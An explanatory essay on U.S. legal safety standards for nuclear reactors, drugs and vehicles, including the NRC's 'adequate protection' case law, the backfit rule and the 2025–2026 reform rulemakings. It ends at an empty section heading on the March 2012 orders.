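# Legal standards of sufficient safety in drug, reactor and vehicle regulation, and what an AI statute could use

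## What a legal safety standard has to settle

A legal safety standard is the part of a law that sets how safe a product or installation must be before people may sell or run it. The United States Congress usually states that level in a phrase rather than a number, names an agency to apply the phrase, and leaves the courts to settle disputes over how the agency applied it. Laws on nuclear reactors, medicines and motor vehicles have used such phrases for decades, and the phrases differ a good deal between fields. Legislators drafting bills on artificial intelligence have begun to borrow from them.

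Three agencies apply these standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent body that replaced the Atomic Energy Commission in January 1975, licenses civilian reactors under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may go on sale under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes safety rules for vehicles and their equipment under a 1966 act. Congress formally gave the drug and vehicle powers to cabinet secretaries, who act through the agencies.

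The three provisions have few operative words. The NRC reprints the nuclear provision in its April 2025 compilation of statutes. The drug provision is in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, and the vehicle provision is in *Title 49—Transportation*. The Code officially arranges federal statutes by subject, so one provision often has two numbers.

| Field | Provision | Operative words | What the words govern |
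|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Atomic Energy Act, section 182a; 42 U.S.C. 2232 | "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" | The finding that the NRC must be able to make about a facility |
| Drugs | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 505(d); 21 U.S.C. 355 | FDA must refuse if tests "do not show that such drug is safe for use", or for "a lack of substantial evidence" of the claimed effect | The decision on one maker's application |
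| Vehicles | 49 U.S.C. 30111(a) | "practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety, and be stated in objective terms" | The rules that NHTSA writes for all makers |

Section 182a lists what an applicant must put in a license application. That information must enable the Commission to find that there will be adequate protection. The Act does not define "adequate protection", so the courts and the NRC have had to decide what it means.

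Section 505(d) lists grounds for refusal. Some concern the factory, the patent papers or the label, but the central ones concern the drug's safety and effect under the conditions of use on the proposed label. FDA therefore need only decide whether a drug is safe for the use its maker proposes, not whether it is safe in general.

The vehicle provision works differently again, because its three demands fall on the regulator. NHTSA has to make sure that each federal motor vehicle safety standard is "practicable" and has the other two qualities, and the car maker has to build a car that meets each standard. In *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the court described these rules as "minimum performance standards". Thus, under vehicle law, no official finds that a new model, taken as a whole, is safe.

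### The questions every standard answers

Differences of this kind are easier to follow with a fixed set of questions to put to each law:

1. What must someone show?
2. How confident must the decision maker be?
3. Who must do the showing?
4. What kind of evidence counts?
5. May the decision maker weigh cost or benefit?
6. What follows if the showing fails, at the start or years later?

Nuclear law uses separate terms for how safe a plant must be and how sure the regulator must be of it. The required level of safety is "adequate protection", and the required degree of confidence is "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty. Under section 185 of the Atomic Energy Act, before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues a combined license to build and run a plant, it must find reasonable assurance that the plant will operate in conformity with its license, the Act and the regulations.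 Section 189, on hearings, combines the two phrases as "reasonable assurance of adequate protection".

Drug law includes a standard of confidence in its definition of proof. Qualified experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from the investigations that the drug will have its claimed effect. To show that the drug is safe, the maker must supply adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable".

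The vehicle statute flatly bans making nonconforming vehicles or equipment for sale, which is hard to reconcile with mass production. *Wagner Electric Corporation v. Volpe* describes an example. Manufacturers of turn signals and hazard flashers had told regulators that they could not eliminate occasional random failures at a reasonable cost. The industry's own engineering standards allowed a set percentage of such failures, but the regulators doubted that a federal standard could do the same, given the wording of the ban.

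Congress gave the NRC the most discretion over what kind of evidence to require. Section 182a lets the Commission decide by rule what information it needs. In a final rule of October 2026, the NRC says applicants usually combine analyses, test programs, prototype testing and operating experience to show that a new design's safety features will work. The same rule lets an applicant point to an earlier authorization of the design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. The applicant must still explain how that authorization satisfies the NRC's regulations and address any change in the design, the site or the underlying safety assumptions.

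For drugs, Congress itself specified that proof of effectiveness must consist of "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, though how many trials that takes is much disputed. Vehicle standards must be stated in objective terms, so they must rest on repeatable tests with measurable results. NHTSA therefore decides what will count as proof when it writes the standard, before any manufacturer has built a car to meet it.

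The statutes treat cost and benefit differently. Section 182a does not mention cost, and the grounds for refusing a drug in section 505(d) do not include its price or the expense of testing it. Section 505(d) does mention benefit. In it, Congress told FDA to use a structured framework for weighing a drug's risks against its benefits, but added that this does not alter the criteria for approval.

Vehicle law addresses cost most explicitly, through the word "practicable". Erika Jones, then NHTSA's chief counsel, set out the case law in *The Meaning of Practicability and the Vehicle Safety Act* (1988). According to Jones, the agency must consider costs as well as benefits while treating safety as the preeminent factor. It may require technology that does not yet exist, and it must consider whether the public will accept the result.

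Failure at the start has a simple consequence for a reactor or a drug: the plant may not run and the drug may not go on sale. Later failure calls on other powers:

- The NRC may revoke a license for a material false statement, for breach of its terms, or because of newly revealed conditions that would have justified refusing it in the first place. In cases of extreme importance to health and safety, it may enter a plant and operate it before the usual procedures have run.
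- FDA must withdraw an approval, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or undermines the earlier proof. Where there is "an imminent hazard to the public health", the Secretary may suspend the approval immediately, and may not delegate that decision.
- For vehicles, the remedies operate on products already on the road. The maker has to notify owners of defects and noncompliance, and has to remedy them.

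### Permission first, or certification by the maker

Reactors and drugs both need government permission in advance. A reactor license covers a particular plant at a particular site and carries continuing conditions. The older route has two steps, a construction permit and then an operating license. On the combined route, the Commission decides most matters before construction and writes into the license the inspections, tests and analyses the owner must perform and the criteria for passing them. Before startup, the Commission must find that the plant has met those criteria.

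The U.S. Code bars anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce without premarket approval, which covers a product and its labeled uses. FDA must approve the application or offer the maker a hearing within 180 days, unless the maker agrees to more time.

A maker cannot prove that a drug works without giving it to people, so Congress set a separate, lower standard for trials. A trial may begin 30 days after the maker submits its plans and safety information, and FDA may halt it if it finds an "unreasonable risk" to the subjects, taking into account the disease and their health.

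Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standards and sells it without prior government approval. The vehicle safety chapter of *Title 49, United States Code* follows that order, starting with standards, then a prohibition on noncomplying vehicles, certification of compliance, and notification and remedies. The government checks compliance afterward. The Secretary of Transportation must keep a five-year plan for testing the standards that the Secretary considers "capable of being tested", and may change the plan's priorities at any time.

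These arrangements determine who carries the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence leaves the decision maker unconvinced. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.1117 Burden of proof* (2010), which covers one type of nuclear proceeding, uses the phrase "risk of non-persuasion". Under the NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*, "the applicant or the proponent of an order" bears that risk in NRC hearings generally, unless the presiding officer rules otherwise. A company that wants a license must therefore persuade the Commission, but the NRC's staff must do the persuading if they want to impose an order on a company that already has a license.

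On the combined route, opponents of a plant who ask for a hearing shortly before start-up must also make a prima facie showing, one strong enough to call for an answer, that the plant has not met or will not meet one of the criteria. They must then show what missing that criterion would mean for safe operation.

The grounds for refusing a drug put the burden on its maker. FDA must refuse approval when it has "insufficient information to determine whether such drug is safe", even if it has no evidence of harm. If none of the grounds for refusal applies, FDA must approve the drug, even if its officials are uneasy. Similarly, the Atomic Energy Act requires the Commission to issue an operating license once it has made the required findings, unless someone has shown good cause against it.

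In vehicle regulation, the government carries the burden of proof at two stages. NHTSA first has to justify the standard. Jones recounts *H & H Tire Co. v. DOT*, a 1972 case about a rule requiring retreaded tires to meet many of the performance requirements for new ones. The court found that existing retreads could not comply, that the industry's best efforts might fall short, and that NHTSA had acted without adequate study. Once a standard is in place, the agency has to find violations of it. A maker whose car meets every standard can sell it without proving anything more, although the car may still turn out to have a safety defect that no standard covers.

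### Statute, regulation, guidance and court review

The statutory phrase ranks above regulations, which in turn rank above guidance. An agency usually makes regulations by publishing a proposal, taking comments and issuing a final text. Regulations bind companies much as statutes do, provided they stay within the power that Congress gave the agency. An agency uses guidance to explain how it reads the law or what it would like to see in an application, but a company may satisfy the law some other way.

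In 2015, Congress amended the U.S. Code to make explicit that NHTSA's vehicle guidelines give nobody any rights and bind neither the agency nor manufacturers. An enforcement action must allege a violation of a statute, standard or regulation, not just a departure from a guideline. The NRC prints a similar notice in its publications, stating that binding requirements appear only in instruments such as laws, regulations and licenses.

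An agency's practice can change substantially without any change to the statute. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced in a medical journal a new default for the number of trials a drug needs. *One and Done*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out that they changed neither the statute nor any regulation and issued no formal guidance, so FDA can reverse the policy at any time without a formal process.

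Nuclear rules are changing through a more formal process. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, and the agency proposed eight rules in July and August 2026 alone, according to the *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group. In October the agency finalized a rule designed to complete most contested hearings in about a year. The rule does not change the standards for obtaining a license, according to the agency's announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

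As a last step, a company or an affected member of the public can ask a federal court to set aside many of these decisions. The judges check whether the agency kept within the statute, followed the required procedure and had support for its conclusions, but they do not repeat the safety review. Who can bring the case also varies. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interest a licensing proceeding may affect can ask to join it, and courts can review the final order. Section 505 of the drug law gives the appeal to the applicant, who has sixty days to challenge a refusal or withdrawal and must normally have raised the same objections with FDA first.

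### The two meanings of "substantial evidence"

Section 505 uses "substantial evidence" in two senses. In subsection (d), it means the proof of effectiveness that a drug's maker must supply, based on adequate and well-controlled investigations. In subsection (h), which covers appeals, FDA's findings of fact are conclusive "if supported by substantial evidence". Here the phrase refers to a test, common across administrative law, that judges use to decide whether the record reasonably supports the agency's findings. Congress kept the two meanings separate by limiting the drug-law definition to subsections (d) and (e), which cover refusal and withdrawal of approval.

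Suppose a company tests a migraine drug by asking patients whether their attacks are milder than they remember from the year before. Most say yes. FDA's reviewers write that, without a proper comparison group, nobody can tell the drug's effect from the normal variation in migraines, and the agency refuses approval for lack of substantial evidence. The company appeals. The court asks whether the reviewers' analysis and the rest of the record reasonably support the finding that the study was poorly controlled. It does not decide whether the drug works, and it does not need a clinical trial showing that the drug fails. If the record supports the finding, FDA wins, because the agency has met the courts' standard of substantial evidence in finding that the company did not meet the drug law's separate standard of the same name.

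## How courts and the NRC gave meaning to "adequate protection"

Jamali (2015), a former adviser at the Department of Energy, writes in *Adequate protection at the DOE's nuclear facilities* that the courts and the NRC have deliberately left the meaning of "adequate protection" to the agency's discretion, case by case. However, the Supreme Court decided in 1961 when the regulator must make its safety finding, and a federal appeals court decided in 1987 that the regulator may not consider cost in making it.

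### The Fermi reactor and the timing of the safety finding

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to build the Fermi reactor on the Michigan shore of Lake Erie. The site was about 35 miles from the center of Detroit and 30 from the center of Toledo. The reactor was a fast breeder, a relatively new type that makes about 1.2 times as much fuel as it uses. The Supreme Court recounted this history in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), which arose from the first contested licensing proceeding under the 1954 Act.

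The Commission took advice from a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The Court described the committee's report on the Fermi design as "at best noncommittal" about the reactor's probable safety in operation. In August 1956 the Commission issued a provisional construction permit anyway, without holding a public hearing, as the law then allowed. The permit let the company build the reactor, but before running it the company would have to submit a final hazards report showing "reasonable assurance" that operation would not endanger the public.

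Three labor unions intervened to oppose the permit. After long hearings in 1957, the Commission kept the permit in force. It found reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could operate at the site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". The Commission said it was accepting less assurance than it would require for an operating license. "Undue risk" was the Commission's own phrase, and the D.C. Circuit treated it as substantially equivalent to the Act's "adequate protection" in the 1960 appeal, *International Union of E., R. & M. Wkrs. v. United States*.

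The unions argued that the Commission had to make the full safety finding before construction began. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies' decisions, agreed by a divided vote. The Supreme Court reversed in June 1961.

Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, started from the text of the Act. Section 182a clearly requires the Commission to make a positive finding of adequate protection before a reactor operates. Neither that section nor section 185, which covers construction permits, specifies what the Commission must find before construction, though another part of the Act shows that it must find something about safety. Brennan therefore turned to the Commission's own regulation, which allowed a provisional permit when an applicant could not yet supply all the technical information, if the Commission had enough to give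 reasonable assurance about the general type of reactor.

The Supreme Court read the regulation as requiring two findings with different degrees of certainty, and thought the Commission had good reason for the difference. Reactors were "fast-developing and fast-changing", and engineers might solve a problem during construction that had looked impossible to solve on paper. The majority also gave weight to the Commission's reading because the Commission had to make a new and untried statute work.

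The unions feared that once the company had invested heavily in the plant, the Commission would be unwilling to refuse it a license. Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same concern in the 1954 Senate debate on the bill. The company and the government conceded that the Commission had no authority to consider the investment, and the Court relied on that concession. It said the company was building at its own risk and that "all its funds may go for naught". Industry witnesses had told Congress that imposing this risk was unfair and would discourage investors, but Congress had not changed the text.

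The majority then listed the remaining safeguards. The company had to submit a full hazards report, and the advisory committee had to investigate and report publicly. The unions could contest the operating license at a hearing and then in court. Even with a license, the company could raise the reactor's power only in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, read the same sections the other way in his dissent in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*. He pointed out that only section 182 of the Act requires a finding of adequate protection. Section 185 has no safety standard of its own, and it deems a construction permit to be a "license". On that reading, the company needed the full finding before it could build.

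The majority's approach keeps the required level of safety constant and lets the regulator's confidence grow as the design becomes more definite. This suits a technology that nobody can fully assess on paper, but it protects the public only if the regulator can in practice refuse approval at the end. To show that it could, the majority relied only on the list of safeguards and a presumption that the Commission would not exceed its powers.

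### Cost and the two levels of protection

In *Maine Yankee*, a 1973 licensing case, the Commission itself first ruled on whether a plant's usefulness could affect the safety finding. Parties urged it to weigh costs against benefits, but it refused, reasoning that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed". It accepted that judging a threat to health means judging the size of the risk, but not that a large benefit could make protection against a given risk adequate.

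Twelve years later, the NRC adopted a rule on backfits, the changes it orders at plants it has already approved. The rule required the benefits of most backfits to justify their costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the rule in court, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act forbids the NRC from ever considering cost in such decisions. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument but struck down the rule.

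Judge Mikva's majority opinion divides the NRC's safety powers in two:

- Under section 182a, the NRC must ensure adequate protection. It may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, or when it applies that decision to a particular plant.
- Under section 161, the NRC may order safety measures beyond adequate protection. It does not have to use this power at all, so it may consider cost in deciding whether to use it, and may even apply a strict cost-benefit test.

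Mikva gave several reasons for keeping cost out of adequate protection. The text of section 182a mentions only health and safety, although Congress had written cost-benefit tests into other laws as early as 1936. Mikva also cited the history of the Act. In 1974 a senator asked the Atomic Energy Commission's director of regulation whether cost ever stood in the way of the newest safety devices, and the director replied, "If it costs additional money, it costs additional money." The majority also relied on the Supreme Court's 1961 ruling and on *Maine Yankee*.

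Mikva admitted that the word "adequate" implies discretion, and that a reader might think this discretion extends to cost. He also admitted that the 1961 case concerned only money already spent on one plant. *Maine Yankee* is stronger support, because the agency itself had adopted the cost-blind reading there, although parties pressed it not to.

In its brief, the NRC accepted that no plant could use cost as an excuse for not meeting the current standard, but said that before tightening the standard, it would ask whether the gain in safety justified the expense to plant owners. The majority held that this brought cost into "the very core" of adequate protection. It called the rule "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness" and suspected that the Commission had made it vague on purpose.

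Adequate protection allows some risk. The majority cited a Supreme Court ruling on workplace safety, in which the Court noted that people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. The NRC therefore has to choose an acceptable level of risk, and it must do so without considering cost.

Judge Williams agreed that the rule had to go back to the NRC, and that the NRC may weigh cost when it requires more than adequate protection. He pointed out that some safety devices are cheap to design into a new reactor but very expensive to add to an old one. If the NRC could never consider cost, he argued, it would have to require such a device at every plant or at none.

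He did not join the majority on adequate protection itself. He described a hypothetical in which a very costly measure would save a modest number of lives, but other energy was scarce and losing nuclear power would cause a worse economic shock than those of the 1970s. More people might die from the shortage than the measure would save. He thought such costs would bear on what level of protection was adequate.

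Williams also thought the majority did not need to decide the point, because the NRC was not claiming a right to consider cost under section 182a. That objection is hard to sustain, because the NRC's brief did allow cost to be considered in any new definition of undue risk. In 1989, in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, the D.C. Circuit said it had vacated the 1985 rule because of the consideration of cost in setting the standard. By then the NRC had rewritten the rule. According to the NRC's guidance on backfits, the 1988 version excludes cost from "ensuring, defining, or redefining" adequate protection, and the court upheld it.

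The 1987 ruling makes it very important how the NRC classifies each safety measure. If fire tests showed that a common type of cable burns faster than engineers had believed, the NRC would first have to decide whether adequate protection requires new cable. If it does, every affected plant must install it, even one that would have to close because of the expense. If the plants are already adequately safe without it, the NRC may weigh the cable's cost against its benefit and do nothing. The ruling forbids the NRC to let cost influence the first decision, but it provides no measure of adequacy that judges could use to detect such influence.

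### Compliance as a presumption

In everyday work, the NRC writes detailed regulations and presumes that a plant that complies with them is at least adequately safe. It seldom judges directly whether a plant gives adequate protection. As Jamali describes it, the presumption covers both general rules and the requirements in a plant's own documents, such as its safety analysis report and technical specifications. An owner can therefore plan around known requirements instead of arguing about an undefined phrase.

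The presumption can be rebutted. Jamali quotes Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's guidance on using risk estimates in changes to a plant's license, under which the agency may require action "above and beyond existing regulations". When an owner asks for a change, the NRC may also ask for an analysis showing that adequate protection would continue.

Suppose a plant's emergency pumps meet every rule, but tests elsewhere then show that the pump seals fail at a temperature an accident could produce, which the NRC had not foreseen when it wrote the rules. The plant still complies, but compliance no longer shows that it is safe enough, and the Commission can order better seals. The presumption still helps the owner, because the NRC's staff bear the burden of proof when they want to impose an order.

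Jamali also reports that William Ostendorff, an NRC commissioner, summed up the law as giving the agency extremely broad authority over adequate protection, which it may exercise case by case but only for reasons related to radiological hazards. Ostendorff thought most questions before the Commission were ultimately about how much risk it was willing to accept. The Commission also considers factors such as precedent, regulatory stability and common sense.

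### The safety goals of 1986

The NRC adopted numerical safety goals in a 1986 policy statement, though not as a definition of adequate protection. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of acute death that people living nearby face from all other sources, and no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of fatal cancer. If their ordinary risk of dying of cancer were 2 in 1,000 a year, for example, the plant could add at most 2 in a million.

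To check a plant against these goals, analysts would have to estimate how much radioactive material an accident would release, where the wind would carry it and how many people it would reach. The NRC therefore uses two substitutes that are easier to calculate. The first is core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that a reactor's fuel is badly damaged. It should stay below 10^-4, or 1 in 10,000, and takes the place of the cancer goal. The second is the estimated chance per year of a large early release of radioactive material. It should stay below 10^-5, or 1 in 100,000, and takes the place of the goal for acute deaths. Studies of many plants show that a reactor within these limits generally meets the health goals with some margin.

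A chance of 1 in 10,000 sounds remote, but it adds up. A single reactor exactly at the core damage limit would have about a 0.4 percent chance of core damage over 40 years. For 100 such reactors, if their accidents were independent, the chance of at least one damaged core in that time would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^4,000 ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. The corresponding chance of a large early release would be about 4 percent.

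Meeting the goals is not the legal test, partly because of how analysts estimate risk. They use probabilistic risk assessment, tracing the chains of failures that could cause an accident and estimating how likely each chain is. According to Jamali, the uncertainties in these estimates are too large for the Commission to rely on them completely, and a few plants may have little margin to the limits. The NRC also licensed the existing plants under fixed engineering requirements, before each plant had its own risk assessment.

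The goals are also stricter than the legal minimum. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC states that reactors should "operate routinely only at a prudent margin above adequate protection", and gives the core damage and release limits as an example. A plant that misses one of these limits may still provide adequate protection. The Commission may also require an owner to fix a specific weakness in a plant that meets both.

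Jamali would give the numbers a larger role. He reads the guide as implicitly endorsing a partly numerical definition, under which a plant gives adequate protection if it has enough safety margin, has enough backup systems and meets the health goals. He proposed that the Department of Energy adopt such a definition for its own nuclear facilities, with compliance as the main criterion and the numbers as a second check. This would make hard cases easier to argue about and reduce officials' discretion, but an official would still have to decide how much margin is enough.

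### Discretion and its critics

Critics have faulted the NRC both for requiring too little of plants and for requiring too much. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit collected examples of both complaints from the dispute over backfits. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC's rule had not led it to consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985 the chairman of the NRC's own task force on regulatory reform complained that the staff's backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might have made some plants less safe. An agency with a vague standard can be too lax with one plant and too demanding with another, and neither its critics nor plant owners can easily prove that it has broken the law.

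The main argument for leaving the term undefined is that knowledge changes. The Supreme Court made this point in 1961, and later experience supports it. Congress wrote "adequate protection" in 1954, long before anyone could estimate the core damage frequency of each plant. Any number it had put in the Act would have rested on much poorer knowledge, and changing it would have taken another act of Congress. Because the phrase was undefined, the NRC could tighten its rules as it learned about new hazards and use risk assessment when the method became available.

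The courts have put some limits on the NRC's discretion. They require a positive safety finding before a reactor operates, and that finding cannot take into account sunk investment or the cost of safety measures. The NRC must also tie its reasons to radiological hazards. These limits govern when and on what grounds the Commission decides, but neither the 1961 ruling nor the 1987 one defines how much risk is too much. Critics who call the discretion unchecked are therefore largely right about the level of safety itself. The same flexibility also lets a later Commission loosen its rules without a change to the statute.

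### Executive Order 14300

*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Executive Order 14300, signed May 23, 2025) seeks to change how the NRC uses this flexibility. The order accuses the agency of trying to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without proper regard for the costs of such caution. It directs the NRC to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security "in addition to safety, health, and environmental considerations". A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), describes the aim as "balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy".

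That is very close to what the Commission refused to do in *Maine Yankee*. The D.C. Circuit agreed, holding that the NRC may not consider economic cost when it determines what adequate protection requires. A president cannot amend a statute by order, and this order requires the NRC to carry it out "consistent with applicable law". The NRC may therefore consider benefits when it sets deadlines, organizes its reviews or decides whether to ask for more than adequate protection, but it may not use them to lower adequate protection itself.

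The order also cites the ADVANCE Act of 2024, in which Congress told the NRC to license nuclear power in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" its use or its benefits to society. The Act is a statute, so it carries more legal weight than the order. A measure that adequate protection requires is by definition necessary, so the word "unnecessarily" counts against any argument by a developer that the Act lets the NRC balance benefits against safety.

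The order gave the NRC 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to finish rewriting its regulations. The work is taking longer. In September, NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said that it would continue "well into next year", as Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, reported for Reuters. By early December 2026, the NRC had made these reactor licensing rules final:

- Part 53 offers a new licensing framework for reactors of any technology and relies more on risk assessment. The NRC published it on March 30, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which tracks it as a related rule and not as part of the order's program.
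- A rule on the hearings that the Act requires even when nobody objects to a reactor took effect on May 15. It removes a list of environmental findings that the presiding officer had to make. In *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), the NRC states that the amendments "neither impose new safety requirements nor relax existing ones".
- The rule on designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorized was the first major change to reactor regulations made final under the order, as the agency announced on October 22 in *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).
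- The rule on contested hearings lets a hearing start soon after the NRC admits an objection, instead of waiting for the staff to finish their technical review, according to the announcement carried by Newsroom America. The NRC published it on November 3, as Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, noted for investors.

The NRC has also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose public report was one of the safeguards the Supreme Court listed in 1961. Under a rule announced on November 12, the committee is to focus on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC issued it as a direct final rule, a form meant for changes the agency expects nobody to oppose. The public can comment until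 December 17, according to Gayed's *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026). The committee remains because the Atomic Energy Act establishes it.

The proposals still pending would affect safety requirements more directly. In September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed the main licensing rule and the radiation rule as due to become final in February 2027, and a rule for very small reactors in January. The main licensing proposal runs to 553 pages and contains 17 separate measures, as described in POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Several of them bear on how the NRC judges adequate protection:

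- New definitions would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The accidents on the list that a plant must be designed to withstand determine which equipment has to meet the strictest requirements.
- Applicants could propose their own risk-based alternatives to fixed limits, such as those on temperature, pressure or dose, without asking for an exemption.
- Plant owners could use core damage frequency and the chance of a large early release to show that a change to the plant does not need prior approval. The fixed engineering requirements would stay in place alongside the numbers.
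- An application for a construction permit could contain less detail, provided that the NRC still had enough to make the findings it needs at that stage.

The last of these measures builds on the two-step process the Supreme Court approved in 1961. Throughout the package, the NRC would still base its formal safety findings on "reasonable assurance."

The statutory test stays the same, but the level of safety at plants may still change. The NRC presumes that a plant that follows its rules gives adequate protection, so when it relaxes a rule, an owner normally has to do less to qualify for that presumption. An opponent would then have to persuade a court that the remaining rules are inadequate, or that the agency let cost influence its view of what is adequate.

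The radiation proposal could raise that dispute. Existing rules limit radiation doses and also require plants to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". The NRC would drop the latter requirement and rely on explicit limits. Agency officials argue that the requirement has led to excessive caution at very low doses, and say the existing dose limits would remain. The 1987 ruling allows the NRC to drop the requirement because of its cost only if those limits are enough for adequate protection without it.

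## The backfit rule and the safety orders after Fukushima

The NRC applies the 1987 ruling's two levels of protection through its backfit rule (10 CFR 50.109). The rule determines when the NRC must show that a safety measure is worth its cost, and when the owner must pay for it regardless.

The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the rewritten rule of 1988, arguing that the NRC had to define adequate protection before it could distinguish such protection from extra safety. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in 1989 and let the Commission decide case by case what counts as adequate protection. The NRC (1998) called the rule "substantially the same" ten years later, and the wording of its central test has not changed since.

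### How the rule works

The government publishes the current text online in the eCFR's *Backfitting*. NRC officials who want to impose a change have to answer up to three questions:

1. Is the change a backfit?
2. If so, does one of the rule's exceptions apply?
3. If no exception applies, would the change bring a substantial increase in protection, and does that increase justify the cost?

A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organization that results from a new or amended regulation, or from a new staff interpretation of an old one. If the definition left out interpretations, the staff could avoid the rule by reading an existing regulation more strictly. For newer plants, the rule applies from the day the NRC issues the construction permit or combined license, so it limits what the agency can demand during construction.

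The rule has three exceptions:

- **Compliance.** The plant needs the change to comply with its license, with the NRC's rules or orders, or with the owner's own written commitments.
- **Adequate protection.** The plant needs the change to give adequate protection.
- **Redefinition.** The NRC is defining or redefining the level of protection that counts as adequate.

Under any of these, the NRC does not have to compare costs and benefits, though it must document its reasons. In an emergency, it may act first and write the evaluation afterward. If a change is necessary for adequate protection, the Commission "shall always require" it.

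Cost can still affect how an owner meets such a requirement. Suppose a plant needs protection from a higher flood than its designers expected, and either a wall or relocated pumps would provide it. The owner may ordinarily choose the cheaper option. If the NRC has to prescribe the method, it may also consider cost, provided that the method achieves adequate protection.

When no exception applies, the NRC must show that a measure would add substantial safety, however little it costs, and that its cost is not out of proportion to the safety gained. The rule does not define "substantial", but it lists factors for the agency to consider, including the change in risk to the public, workers' exposure to radiation, the cost of shutting the plant down for the work, and the danger that added complexity creates new problems.

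### The compliance exception at Byron and Braidwood

The compliance exception lets the NRC's staff skip the cost test if they can show that a plant has been violating the rules all along. They used it in 2004 for a letter about debris that could block the recirculation of emergency cooling water in one common type of reactor. The NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors* records that the staff compared costs and benefits for four scenarios and found that costs were higher in some. Because the staff relied on the compliance exception, they did not need to show that the benefits exceeded the costs.

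A dispute over the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois tested how far the exception extends. The dispute concerned safety valves on the pressurizer, the tank that controls pressure in a reactor's cooling system. If the emergency pumps started by mistake, they could fill the tank, and the valves would have to release water instead of steam. If a valve then stuck open, a minor event would become a leak of cooling water.

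The NRC's staff had accepted an analysis of this event by the plants' owner, Exelon, when they approved a power increase in 2001, and they accepted a related analysis in 2004. In October 2015 the staff concluded that those approvals were mistakes and that the plants did not comply with NRC regulations. They invoked the compliance exception, so they offered no cost analysis. Exelon appealed and lost, then appealed again to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official, who ruled in its favor in September 2016.

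The decision depended on what counts as a mistake. When the NRC created the exception in 1985, it said the exception was for owners who had failed to meet known standards because of an omission or a mistake of fact. It did not cover new interpretations of what compliance requires. The reviewers in 2016 found that the earlier staff had made a reasonable engineering judgment, and that their successors were applying a stricter view of the same evidence. The staff would therefore have to justify the demand as an ordinary backfit.

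This prevents the NRC from treating an owner as in violation every time the agency changes its mind, but it also makes poor past judgments hard to correct. If an earlier reviewer knew all the facts and was too lenient, the agency must show that the correction is worth its cost or that the plant is not adequately safe without it.

### Pricing a radiation dose

To compare safety with cost, the NRC puts a dollar value on avoided radiation. It measures the total dose to a population in person-rem. If 1,000 people each receive 1 rem, the total is 1,000 person-rem. In 2012 the agency valued each avoided person-rem at $2,000 and was considering updating that figure, according to its *Evaluation of Options*. It later raised the value to $5,200.

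Consider an invented example. A new cooling system would cost $15 million and cut the frequency of a severe accident by 2 × 10^-5 a year, or one accident in 50,000 years. Such an accident would expose the surrounding population to 2 million person-rem, and the plant will run for another 30 years. The value of the avoided dose is:

2 × 10^-5 × 2,000,000 × $5,200 × 30 = $6.24 million

The $6.24 million benefit is less than half the cost. At the old value of $2,000 per person-rem, the benefit would be $2.4 million. The NRC also discounts future benefits, usually at both 3 and 7 percent a year, which reduces the $6.24 million to about $4.1 million at 3 percent or $2.6 million at 7 percent.

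Besides public health effects, the staff estimate effects on workers and damage to property on and off the site. In this example, each accident would have to cause about $14.6 billion in these additional losses for the undiscounted benefit to match the cost. The result therefore depends heavily on the estimated chance of an accident and on which losses the analysts include.

### The orders of March 2012

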